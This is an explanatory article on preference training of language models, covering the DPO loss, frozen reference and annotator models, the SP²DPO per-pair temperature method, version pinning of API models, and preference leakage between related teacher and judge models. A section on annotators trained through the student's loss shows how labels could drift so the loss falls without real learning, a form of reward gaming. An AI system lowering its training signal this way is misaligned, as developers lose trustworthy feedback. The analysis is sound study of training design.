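# Teacher, student and judge models in preference optimisation, and why annotator models are kept frozen

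## The roles in preference training and what freezing a model means

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between answers. A rater marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the better one. The comparisons originally came mostly from paid human raters. Since about 2022, developers have increasingly used other language models as raters because they work faster and cost far less. Developers often use language models to grade the trained model as well. One training run can therefore involve half a dozen models, though sometimes a single model does several of the jobs. Developers must decide which model does which job, and whether a model that supplies the comparisons may change during training.

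A language model is a large function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. To train the model, a programmer defines a loss, a number that falls as the model's behaviour gets closer to what the programmer wants. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training program uses it to adjust all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this on a vast body of text. Supervised fine-tuning repeats it on a smaller set of prompts with good answers, so that the model replies to a request instead of continuing it. Preference optimisation usually comes next.

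### One run from start to finish

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained a chat model from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion weights. They first fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had generated. Then they took UltraFeedback, a public dataset with some 64,000 prompts. Four different language models had answered each prompt, and GPT-4 had scored the answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, Tunstall and colleagues kept the answer with the highest mean score as the "chosen" one and drew one of the other three at random as the "rejected" one. A prompt with two answers labelled this way is a preference pair. Training on these pairs uses only which answer was chosen and ignores the scores.

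Each weight update used a batch of 32 pairs, and a training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers to two-turn questions from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model, Zephyr won 90.6% of the comparisons.

The comparisons seem to have contributed something that imitation did not. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model scored 6.64 on MT-Bench. One pass over the preference pairs raised this to 7.00, whereas one pass of further supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked answers lowered it to 6.19. Preference training straight from the pretrained model gave 4.76, and the model struggled even to keep to a conversational format. GPT-4 awarded all of these scores, which affects how far they can be trusted.

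### The DPO loss

The training step in that run used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shortcut to replace an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer, then trains the language model to get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

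Rafailov and colleagues began from a standard model of choice, in which the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If a model maximises reward minus the drift penalty exactly, its reward function must have the form

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

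where $\pi^*$ is that best model and $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and $Z(x)$ cancels. No separate reward model is necessary, because the language model's own probabilities do its work. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the amount by which training has shifted the log-probability of an answer $y$. The loss is then

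$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The prompt is $x$, the chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. The model being trained has weights $\theta$ and gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, a copy of the starting model, gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The developer sets the constant $\beta$.

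For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, as in Zephyr, a reference model might give the chosen answer in a pair a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35, which makes it about 150 times more likely to write the rejected one. The model in training starts as a copy, so both log-ratios are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some updates, the model gives both answers −38. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the term in brackets is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.474. The factor that scales the pair's gradient also falls, from 0.05 at the start to $\beta\,\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.038. If the model had moved the same amount in the wrong direction, the factor would be 0.062.

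Only the difference between the two shifts enters the loss. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen by 1 and the rejected answer's by 6, the loss would still be 0.474. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* that both probabilities usually fall during training.

The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move before a pair has little further effect on it. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.9, the two shifts must differ by about 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 7 at $\beta = 0.3$. A larger $\beta$ thus keeps the model closer to the reference, which is how Rafailov and colleagues use it. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives each pair its own $\beta$, describes larger values as pushing the model harder away from the reference. That holds for the first step, where the gradient grows with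 $\beta$, but a larger $\beta$ also makes the pair's gradient fade sooner as the model moves.

### The reference model

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) gives the usual definition of the reference model as a frozen copy of the model at initialisation. "Frozen" means that its weights don't change. The training program runs the pair through it to get two probabilities but never updates it. According to Rafailov and colleagues, staying close to the reference keeps the trained model near the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) observes that the reference is almost always the model as it was just after supervised fine-tuning. Some methods update the reference during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues blend a fraction of the current weights into it at every step, or overwrite it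 at fixed intervals, and report better results than with a fixed reference.

A reference model supplies no labels, though. Refreshing it changes the point from which DPO measures drift, but doesn't change the preference pairs. Success with refreshed references is therefore weak evidence, at best, about whether the labelling model can change too.

### Teachers, annotators and two kinds of judge

The model in training is the student. Tunstall and colleagues use "the teacher model" for both GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote dialogues for the student to imitate, and GPT-4, which scored answers written by other models. A model that writes training texts passes on their facts and style, while one that labels answers for DPO provides only one bit per pair. It helps to use "teacher" for any model whose output trains the student, and "annotator" for a teacher that only labels or scores answers.

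By that measure, the models that wrote the answers in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) were teachers too. For each prompt, the paper drew four models at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4. GPT-4 also scored the answers, so on roughly a quarter of the prompts it scored its own answer alongside three others.

An annotator can also score the student's new answers during training. Many papers call such a model "the judge", but they use the same word for a model that grades the finished student. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds in one experiment. Judges from the Qwen3 family, with up to 14 billion weights, score new answers from students with 4 to 8 billion weights, and those scores drive the students' weight updates. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then evaluates the students on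 about 1,000 held-out prompts. The Qwen3 models here are training judges. "Judge" without a qualifier is best kept for a model like gpt-oss-120b in its grading role, whose verdicts are reported as results but not used to train the student. The two roles are not fully separate in this experiment, because the Qwen3 judges learned to score from gpt-oss-120b's annotations.

The overlap exists because a team with a working prompt for scoring answers can use it both to label preference data and to evaluate models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the tools that made preference labels cheap also made large-scale evaluation possible.

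### Offline labels, online scores and what stays frozen

UltraFeedback uses offline annotation, since all its labels existed before the student began training. Online annotation labels answers that the student generates during training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current student generates two answers, an annotator picks one, and the student is immediately trained on that pair with DPO.

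More often, online training uses numerical scores. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares a group of answers that the student writes to the same prompt. If a training judge gives four answers the scores 3, 5, 6 and 6, GRPO subtracts the mean, 5, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.22, to get −1.63, 0, 0.82 and 0.82. The update then makes the tokens of the two best answers more probable and those of the worst less probable. Adding the same amount to all four scores would not change the update, and if all four scores were equal, they would contribute nothing to it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and kept a mild penalty for drifting from a reference model. Liu and colleagues used 8 answers and dropped the penalty because they found no benefit from it.

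Online training has the advantage of giving feedback on what the student currently does. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of fine-tuning a student of 1.3 billion weights on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, which were either sampled once from the initial model or sampled afresh from the current one. The two worked about equally well early on, but sampling once later fell clearly behind. This result may not carry over to much larger students, or to tasks without checkable answers.

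Keeping the annotator frozen takes almost no effort in offline training. Once GPT-4 had scored the last answer in UltraFeedback, OpenAI could have retrained it or switched it off without changing any of the pairs. An update matters only during labelling, when a company may change a commercial model. He et al. therefore recommend fixing the exact model version.

In online preference training, the annotator scores the student's answers throughout the run. Freezing the annotator means keeping its weights fixed, so the same answer would get the same score at step 1,000 as at step 1, apart from randomness in the judge's output. The student's answers keep changing, however, so a frozen judge can become less accurate while remaining consistent. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for reward models, which are trained on the initial student's answers and go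 "stale" as the student's later answers resemble them less. Its remedy is to skip the reward model and have an off-the-shelf language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10, without training the rater at any point. The iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* instead continues to train the reward model on the student's recent answers, with 10% older data mixed in, and resets the reference model to the current student. The reward model stays frozen within a round and changes between rounds.

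A frozen annotator can still be closely related to the student. In one experiment by Lee and colleagues, the rater and the initial student were the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. Training then changed the student's weights while the rater's stayed fixed. Two models also count as related when one derives from the other, or when both come from one family and so share a backbone, the underlying pretrained model.

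### How AI feedback came in

In the earliest work, people still did the grading. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes training a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The student model wrote two answers to a provocative prompt. A separate "feedback model", typically a plain pretrained one, received both answers as options (A) and (B), together with one of 16 written principles, and its probabilities for the two letters became the label. The researchers trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning against it to produce the final assistant. Crowdworkers who compared the assistants in conversation rated those trained with AI feedback as more harmless than those trained with human feedback alone.

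Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI labels with human labels. The large version of Google's PaLM 2 labelled answers for a student that started from the extra-small version. Human evaluators preferred the student's summaries to those of the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% when the student was trained on human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. When the extra-small model did the labelling itself, evaluators still preferred the student's summaries 68% of the time.

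UltraFeedback and Zephyr, both from October 2023, also used GPT-4 for evaluation. In UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to train a reward model and then a student of 13 billion weights, and they used GPT-4 again to judge how often that student beat its competitors. On 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual human annotators 59.7% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. On 266 pairs, it gave the student an average win rate of 67.3%, against 64.3% from a human majority. These averages are close partly because larger differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 gave the student a win rate of 61.0% and the humans gave it 46.3%; on another, the figures were 57.1% and 68.1%, though these samples are small.

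Tunstall and colleagues said the main limitation of their study was its use of GPT-4 as an evaluator, because GPT-4 is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it". Two and a half years later, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, still lists the key questions as how well AI labels match human judgement and how their bias affects the model trained on them.

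Three pairs of roles can fall to one model or to related ones:

| Roles | How they come together | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher and judge | The model that wrote or labelled the training data, or a relative of it, grades the student | GPT-4 annotates and then evaluates, in the work of Cui and colleagues and Tunstall and colleagues | The student picks up traits that the judge favours, and its score rises further than its quality |
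| Student and judge | A model, or a relative of it, grades its own answers | Outside any training run: GPT-4's own score of 8.99 on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as grader | The judge rates its own style or its own mistakes too highly |
| Student and annotator | The student, its starting checkpoint or a relative of it supplies the labels or scores | The extra-small PaLM 2 rates a student that began as the same checkpoint, in the work of Lee and colleagues | The student's errors return as training signal; if the two share live weights, the standard shifts with every update |

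## SP²DPO: a pipeline with separate annotators, students and judges

A developer can try to avoid these overlaps by giving each role to a different model, as He and colleagues do in SP²DPO (Semantic Per-Pair DPO), the January 2026 method that gives every preference pair its own β. The annotators are Qwen-Max from Alibaba, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The students are four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 4 to 8 billion weights each. The judge is GPT-4-turbo, also from OpenAI. The researchers never update an annotator while a student trains, and no annotator also serves as the judge.

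### From two answers to a temperature

The preference pairs come from a version of UltraFeedback that picks the chosen and rejected answers by the same rule as Zephyr. He and colleagues started with 61,135 pairs and removed 11 duplicates and 101 pairs with an empty field. They lost another 1,063 to timeouts, malformed replies and content filters, which left 59,960.

For each pair, an annotator reads the prompt and both answers, which are already marked as winner and loser. It returns a category for the main difference between the answers (safety, factuality, instruction-following, reasoning, helpfulness or style) and two scores from 0 to 1. The scores are magnitude, which is the size of the difference, and confidence, which is how reliable that difference is, including whether the marked winner is the better answer. Each annotator does this three times under differently worded instructions,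 which ask it to act as an auditor wary of wrong labels, to estimate how much a student could learn from the pair, or to compare the answers directly. The three annotators give nine replies per pair, about 540,000 in all.

The annotators never propose a value of β, which He and colleagues call a temperature. A fixed formula computes it from the magnitude $g$ and the confidence $c$:

$$\beta = 0.03 + 0.27\,g\,c.$$

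For each annotator, the pipeline takes the median over the three prompts so that one odd reply doesn't skew the result. It then averages the three annotators' temperatures, and the final temperature always lies between 0.03 and 0.3. The category is used only for later inspection.

In one published example, the task is to decide whether "award_winner is starting organization" follows from "award_winner is beginning organization". Qwen-Max gave a magnitude of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 under all three prompts, so its product is 0.72 and its temperature is 0.03 + 0.27 × 0.72, or 0.224. GPT-5-mini's three products were 0.63, 0.315 and 0.72, with a median of 0.63, which gives a temperature of 0.200. Gemini's product was 0.42 each time, which gives 0.143. The student trains on this pair with β set to the mean of the three temperatures, 0.189.

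The example also shows what the annotators miss. The two sentences mean the same thing, so the right answer is yes. Both answers say no, and the chosen one misquotes the second sentence as a statement about a journalist. If anything, the rejected answer is better. Yet all nine replies put the confidence at 0.7 or higher. Even a low confidence score could only have lowered the temperature β towards 0.03. It couldn't have reversed the pair, because β is never negative.

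### What a larger temperature does

He and colleagues want clear, reliable preferences to count for more, and a larger β has that effect at the start of training. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ scales each pair's gradient, where the margin $m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$ is the difference between the two answers' shifts. When $m$ is 0, as it is at the start, the factor is half of β, or 0.112 when β is 0.224 and 0.015 when β is at its minimum of 0.03.

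Because β is also the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model, the effect reverses as the margin grows. At a margin of about 10, pairs with β = 0.03 and β = 0.3 have roughly equal gradient factors, and at a margin of 20 the factor is 14 times larger for β = 0.03. The student would have to move ten times as far from the reference on a pair the annotators judged trivial as on a decisive one to reach the same loss. One pass over the data may never move the student that far, in which case the initial gradient matters most.

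Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, also raise β when the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one, but for the opposite reason, to make the updates more cautious. In experiments with Pythia, a family of small open models, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a student with 1.4 billion weights from about 42% to 33% when the two answers were similar, but a larger β helped when they were far apart. Wu and colleagues measure this gap from the student's own margins during training, so β changes as the student does, whereas He and colleagues fix their β values in advance. Wu and colleagues also average the gap over each batch, because they found that a separate β for every pair can make training unstable.

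### Why the annotators stay frozen

As with other offline labels, freezing the annotators took almost no effort. Computing the temperatures before training also produced a file of every magnitude, confidence and temperature, where readers can find mistakes like the one about the journalist. All four students trained on the same file, so He and colleagues had to annotate the data only once. If the annotators had changed along with the student, each student would have needed its own half a million replies.

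He and colleagues couldn't easily have trained these annotators anyway, because they used them through APIs, interfaces that pass text to a company's model and return its reply without exposing weights or gradients. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, but it runs on data the customer supplies, and the customer can't connect the model to another model's loss. OpenAI will also stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027.

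The drawback of a fixed schedule is that a pair keeps its temperature whether the student mastered it early on or still gets it wrong. The SP²DPO paper acknowledges this and suggests, as future work, adjusting the temperatures to the student's current competence. That would again raise the question of what is allowed to change the temperatures.

### An annotator trained through the student's loss

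Suppose a developer trains the annotator's weights together with the student's to lower the same DPO loss. If a pair has a margin of −1 at a temperature of 1, the student has moved towards the rejected answer, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{1})$, or 1.313. The student can reduce this loss by learning to prefer the chosen answer, but the annotator can also reduce it by swapping the labels. Swapping them changes the margin to +1 and lowers the loss to 0.313 without the student learning anything.

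Gradient descent would find this route by itself. Let the annotator give a probability $p$ that answer A is better than answer B, and let $m$ now be the student's margin in favour of A. With β = 1, the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p} = -m.$$

Each update therefore raises $p$ if the student already favours A and lowers it if the student favours B. The student's own updates then move $m$ towards the new label, which makes the next change of label larger. At the start every margin is 0, so the labels don't move. The direction in which they later move depends on the student's first few updates, including any mistakes. The loss can end up close to zero with any set of labels, even if every label is wrong.

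An annotator that sets only the temperature, as in SP²DPO, has a milder version of the same problem. It can lower the loss by giving less weight to the pairs the student gets wrong, though it can't swap the answers. For example, if the student has a margin of −10 on a pair, cutting the temperature from 0.224 to 0.03 reduces the loss from 2.34 to 0.85.

This argument rests on the form of the loss, and He and colleagues did not test it experimentally. It applies even to an accurate annotator, which would receive the same gradient. A developer could stop the drift by adding a strong enough penalty for departing from the original labels, but those labels would then serve the same purpose as a frozen annotator.

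The argument covers only updates that come through the student's loss. An annotator's weights can change in other ways, such as by copying in the student's weights, either outright or as a slowly moving average. No gradient from the loss then reaches the annotator, so training doesn't favour labels that are easy to satisfy. But copying also transfers whatever the student has learned, including its mistakes, and experiments on self-distillation test how fast the annotator can safely be updated this way.

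Another way is to train the annotator separately, with its own loss and evidence from outside the student, such as new human comparisons or answers checked by a program. An annotator that shifted its labels to favour the student's answers would then have a higher loss wherever the evidence disagreed. The reliability of this training depends on that evidence and on whether it still covers the student's answers as they change. Research on judges trained alongside the student covers this case.

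### Results on four students

He and colleagues tested the students on AlpacaEval 2.0, a later version of the benchmark that Tunstall and colleagues used. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often a student would beat a fixed baseline model if both wrote answers of the same length. These are the results, in per cent:

| Student | Before preference training | DPO, best of three fixed values of β | SP²DPO, all annotators and prompts | SP²DPO, best schedule |
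|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 7.45 | 6.82 | 7.55 (GPT-5-mini, learning-signal prompt) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 41.08 | 41.02 | 42.15 (Qwen-Max, comparison prompt) |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | 32.57 | not run | 31.23 (Gemini, comparison prompt) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 (all annotators and prompts) |

SP²DPO beat ordinary DPO on two of the four students, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. This comparison favours SP²DPO, because He and colleagues picked the best schedule for each student by its score on the benchmark itself, from between 9 and 16 candidates, whereas ordinary DPO had three. The natural default, which uses all annotators and prompts, scored slightly below ordinary DPO on all three students it was tested on. The differences are also small for a benchmark with 805 prompts. If each comparison were a plain win or loss, a win rate of 41% would have a standard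 error of about 1.7 points, though comparing two students on the same prompts removes part of that noise.

The annotators' judgements seem to carry some information. When He and colleagues drew each temperature at random between 0.03 and 0.3, the students scored 6.02 (Qwen), 39.35 (Gemma) and 32.02 (Llama), each lower than the same student trained with the full set of annotators. A cleaner control would have shuffled the annotators' own temperatures among the pairs, because random draws also change how common high and low temperatures are.

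In practice, SP²DPO mainly lets a developer skip the search for a good fixed β. It roughly matches a tuned DPO run in quality for students of this size on this one benchmark.

Freezing an annotator's weights did not make its effect on the student predictable. Trained on the same pairs with temperatures from Gemini, Mistral scored 31.23 when Gemini was given the comparison prompt and 20.98 when it was given the auditor prompt. The low score may come from an unlucky training run of the kind Wu and colleagues warn about, since no other single-annotator schedule fell nearly so far below its neighbours. Still, a developer who wants a fixed annotator has to fix its prompt as well as its weights.

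### How separate the roles were

No model in SP²DPO both annotates and judges, but some of the models come from the same developer. OpenAI made both GPT-5-mini, which annotates, and GPT-4-turbo, which judges. Qwen-Max annotates for a Qwen student, and Gemini annotates for Gemma, another Google model. Models from one developer may share training data and style, even if they don't share a backbone.

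The older labels create a more serious overlap. The annotators set only how much each preference should count. GPT-4's ratings had already determined which answer won when Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback. Every trained student in the table therefore learned GPT-4's preferences and was then graded by GPT-4-turbo. Ordinary DPO used the same labels, so the overlap may not bias the comparison between the methods much, but it could raise the trained students' scores relative to the untrained ones.

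The single-annotator runs offer a rough check on whether students scored higher when their annotator was related to the judge or to the student. If GPT-4-turbo favoured students trained on another OpenAI model's schedules, GPT-5-mini's schedules should have done best. They did for the Qwen student, where all three beat all six schedules from the other annotators. But for Gemma and Mistral, GPT-5-mini's best schedule scored lower than the best from each of the other two annotators, and for Llama the three annotators' best schedules were within 0.1 points of one another. Annotators also did no better with students from their own model family. Qwen-Max was the worst annotator for the Qwen student, and Gemini came second for Gemma.

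That is weak evidence, because an annotator here influences the student only through the temperature, which is one number per pair, and none of the annotator's text reaches the student. A judge's preferences can influence a student much more through training texts or the choice of winners, and studies of preference leakage have measured a bias towards related models in those settings.

He and colleagues also ran no experiment in which one model held two roles. For example, GPT-4-turbo could have set the temperatures for the same pairs and students, then graded the results alongside human raters. If its grades had shown a larger gain than the human ratings did, the difference would have measured the benefit of separation. SP²DPO shows that keeping the roles separate is practical, although it requires the annotation step, but it does not show how much separation helps.

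### Silent changes and pinned versions

A provider can also change an annotator that is accessed through an API. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common programming faults in software that uses language models, distinguishes aliases from snapshots. The provider may point an alias such as "gpt-4o" to a newer model at any time, whereas a snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" should always refer to the same model. Pinning a version means requesting the snapshot.

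Providers do change the model behind an alias. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Such changes can be large enough to matter. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on predicting an electronic property of materials, and one change by the provider shifted the error by nearly half an electronvolt within a day.

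He and colleagues pinned two of their three annotators to dated versions, "qwen-max-2025-01-25" and "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". They list the third only as "gemini-2.0-flash", although Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* includes a numbered version, "gemini-2.0-flash-001". The judge is also undated. If Gemini had changed halfway through the annotation, the effect would have been limited, because each annotator makes up a third of the average. Even a jump from the lowest temperature to the highest would have moved a pair's β by only 0.09, and the pair's winner would have stayed the same. An online run is more exposed to such changes because it needs the annotator until training ends.

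A date in the name is not a reliable sign of a fixed model. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) pins its OpenAI judges and warns that Anthropic and Google models, whose names carry no date, may change without notice. But according to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's undated names have referred to fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation. Outsiders have to trust the provider on this, because none of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered a way to check that the model answering a request was the one in the provider's published evaluations.

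Fixed weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour, because the provider's surrounding software also affects the replies. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeatedly measured a Claude model under a name that Anthropic documents as frozen. One component of the model's bias halved between measurements, while a related one stayed unchanged. The paper recommends recording the date of every reply along with the model's name, and He and colleagues did log the times of their requests. A developer who needs more certainty can run a known version of an open-weight model, which *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes as "*fixed* by definition".

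Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI will shut down "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" on December 11, 2026. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, cites June 1, 2026 as the documented end of the Gemini 2.0 models. A copy of OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* gives October 23, 2026 for GPT-4-turbo. Losing the annotators does little harm to SP²DPO, because a new student can train on the saved temperatures. Losing the judge matters more, because a new student needs new grades, and those from a different judge would not be comparable with the ones in the table.

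## Preference leakage: a judge related to the teacher

SP²DPO's students learned from GPT-4's choices, and GPT-4-turbo then graded the students. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a link between teacher and judge can raise a student's score. A student that trains on a model's answers picks up the model's style, format and wording along with its knowledge. A judge related to that model may reward those features even when they don't improve the answer. Li and colleagues call the resulting score inflation preference leakage.

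### Three kinds of relatedness

The teacher and judge are most closely related when they are the same model, which both writes the training data and grades the student. The next closest relation is inheritance, where a developer made one of the two models by fine-tuning the other or by training a new model on the other's answers. The loosest relation is belonging to the same model family, such as GPT. Models in a family usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining data. Outsiders often can't tell whether one model inherits from another, because most companies don't disclose what they train on.

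Li and colleagues define preference leakage as the case where a judge related to the teacher gives the student a higher average score than an unrelated judge of comparable ability would.

### The experiment and its score

The experiment used three models as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini-1.5-flash from Google and LLaMA-3.3-70B from Meta. Each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, producing six students. They used the pretrained versions of both backbones because the chat versions might already have picked up traits from another model. For each backbone, they compared the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and all three teachers judged every pair.

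To calculate the preference leakage score, let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of teacher $i$ when it competes with the student of teacher $j$. Let $a_i$ be the average of the win rates that the two judges give to student $i$. Then

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-a_i}{a_i} + \frac{w_{jj}-a_j}{a_j}\right), \qquad a_i = \frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}, \quad a_j = \frac{w_{jj}+w_{ji}}{2}.$$

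Suppose each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60%, and the other judge gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, and the related judge's win rate is 10 points higher, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. The score for that pair is 18.4%.

If the judges can't declare ties, every win for one student is a loss for the other, so the two halves of the formula contain the same information. The score then depends on how much the two judges disagree about the contest between the students, and it is positive when each judge favours its own student. In the real case, the judges were 18.3 points apart.

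These are the scores in per cent, including three pairs that Li and colleagues added later with Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| LLaMA and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
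| Gemini and Claude | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

For the first three pairs, Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times. The preference leakage score stayed clearly above zero for both pairs that included Gemini, but not for GPT-4o and LLaMA. The exact scores are less reliable. When the team reworded the judges' instructions, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral as the student rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A repeat in Chinese with a Qwen3-8B student averaged 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

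### Bias or judging skill

The score compares two judges, each related to one of the students, and leaves out the unrelated judge that the definition requires. It therefore can't show which judge is wrong, or whether their disagreement comes from bias.

Differences in skill alone could produce positive leakage scores, because a strong model is likely to be both a better teacher and a better judge than a weak one. Suppose student A's answer is better than student B's 60% of the time. Judge A always picks the better answer, so it gives student A a 60% win rate, while judge B guesses at random and gives student A 50%. The leakage score is then about 10%, even though neither judge favours either student.

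The experiment does contain a check, because the third model also judged every pair and had taught neither student. Li and colleagues printed the raw win rates in the first version of the paper, from February 2025. For the Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2.0, the first-named student's win rates were, in per cent:

| Students | Judge related to the first | Judge related to the second | Unrelated judge |
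|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 55.1 | 36.8 | 49.5 (LLaMA) |
| LLaMA's against Gemini's | 39.5 | 22.6 | 43.1 (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o's against LLaMA's | 61.6 | 60.3 | 65.8 (Gemini) |

Compared with the unrelated judge, Gemini favoured its own student by 12.7 points in one contest and 20.5 in the other. GPT-4o favoured its student by 5.6 points against Gemini's and marked it down by 4.2 against LLaMA's. LLaMA marked its student down by 3.6 points in one contest and favoured it by 5.5 in the other. The Qwen students show the same pattern. Most of the leakage in the original three pairs therefore seems to come from Gemini.

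An unrelated judge has its own biases, but comparison with human votes also suggests that judges favour their own students. Three annotators compared the Mistral students' answers to 100 of the questions, and the majority vote gave GPT-4o's student a win rate of 53.0% against Gemini's. On the same questions, Gemini gave it 40.2% and GPT-4o gave it 58.4%. Random errors would have pulled Gemini's figure towards 50%, not below it, so lack of skill is a poor explanation. In the contest between LLaMA's student and Gemini's, Gemini gave its own student a win rate 18.9 points above the human figure. With only 100 questions, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes GPT-4o's lean of 5 or 6 points uncertain and Gemini's much less so.

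Gemini can't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-4o and Claude also score above 10% on average, while the pairs that combine LLaMA with GPT-4o or Claude stay near zero. Li and colleagues first explained the GPT-4o and LLaMA result by suggesting that GPT-4o favours LLaMA models, which would extend to LLaMA's students and cancel GPT-4o's preference for its own. Their evidence came from older MT-Bench comparisons, in which GPT-4 preferred LLaMA-2 to other models 79.5% of the time and humans did so 73.6% of the time. The human votes on the Mistral students don't support this explanation, because GPT-4o gave its own student 67.8% against LLaMA's on the 100 questions, compared with 62.0% from humans.

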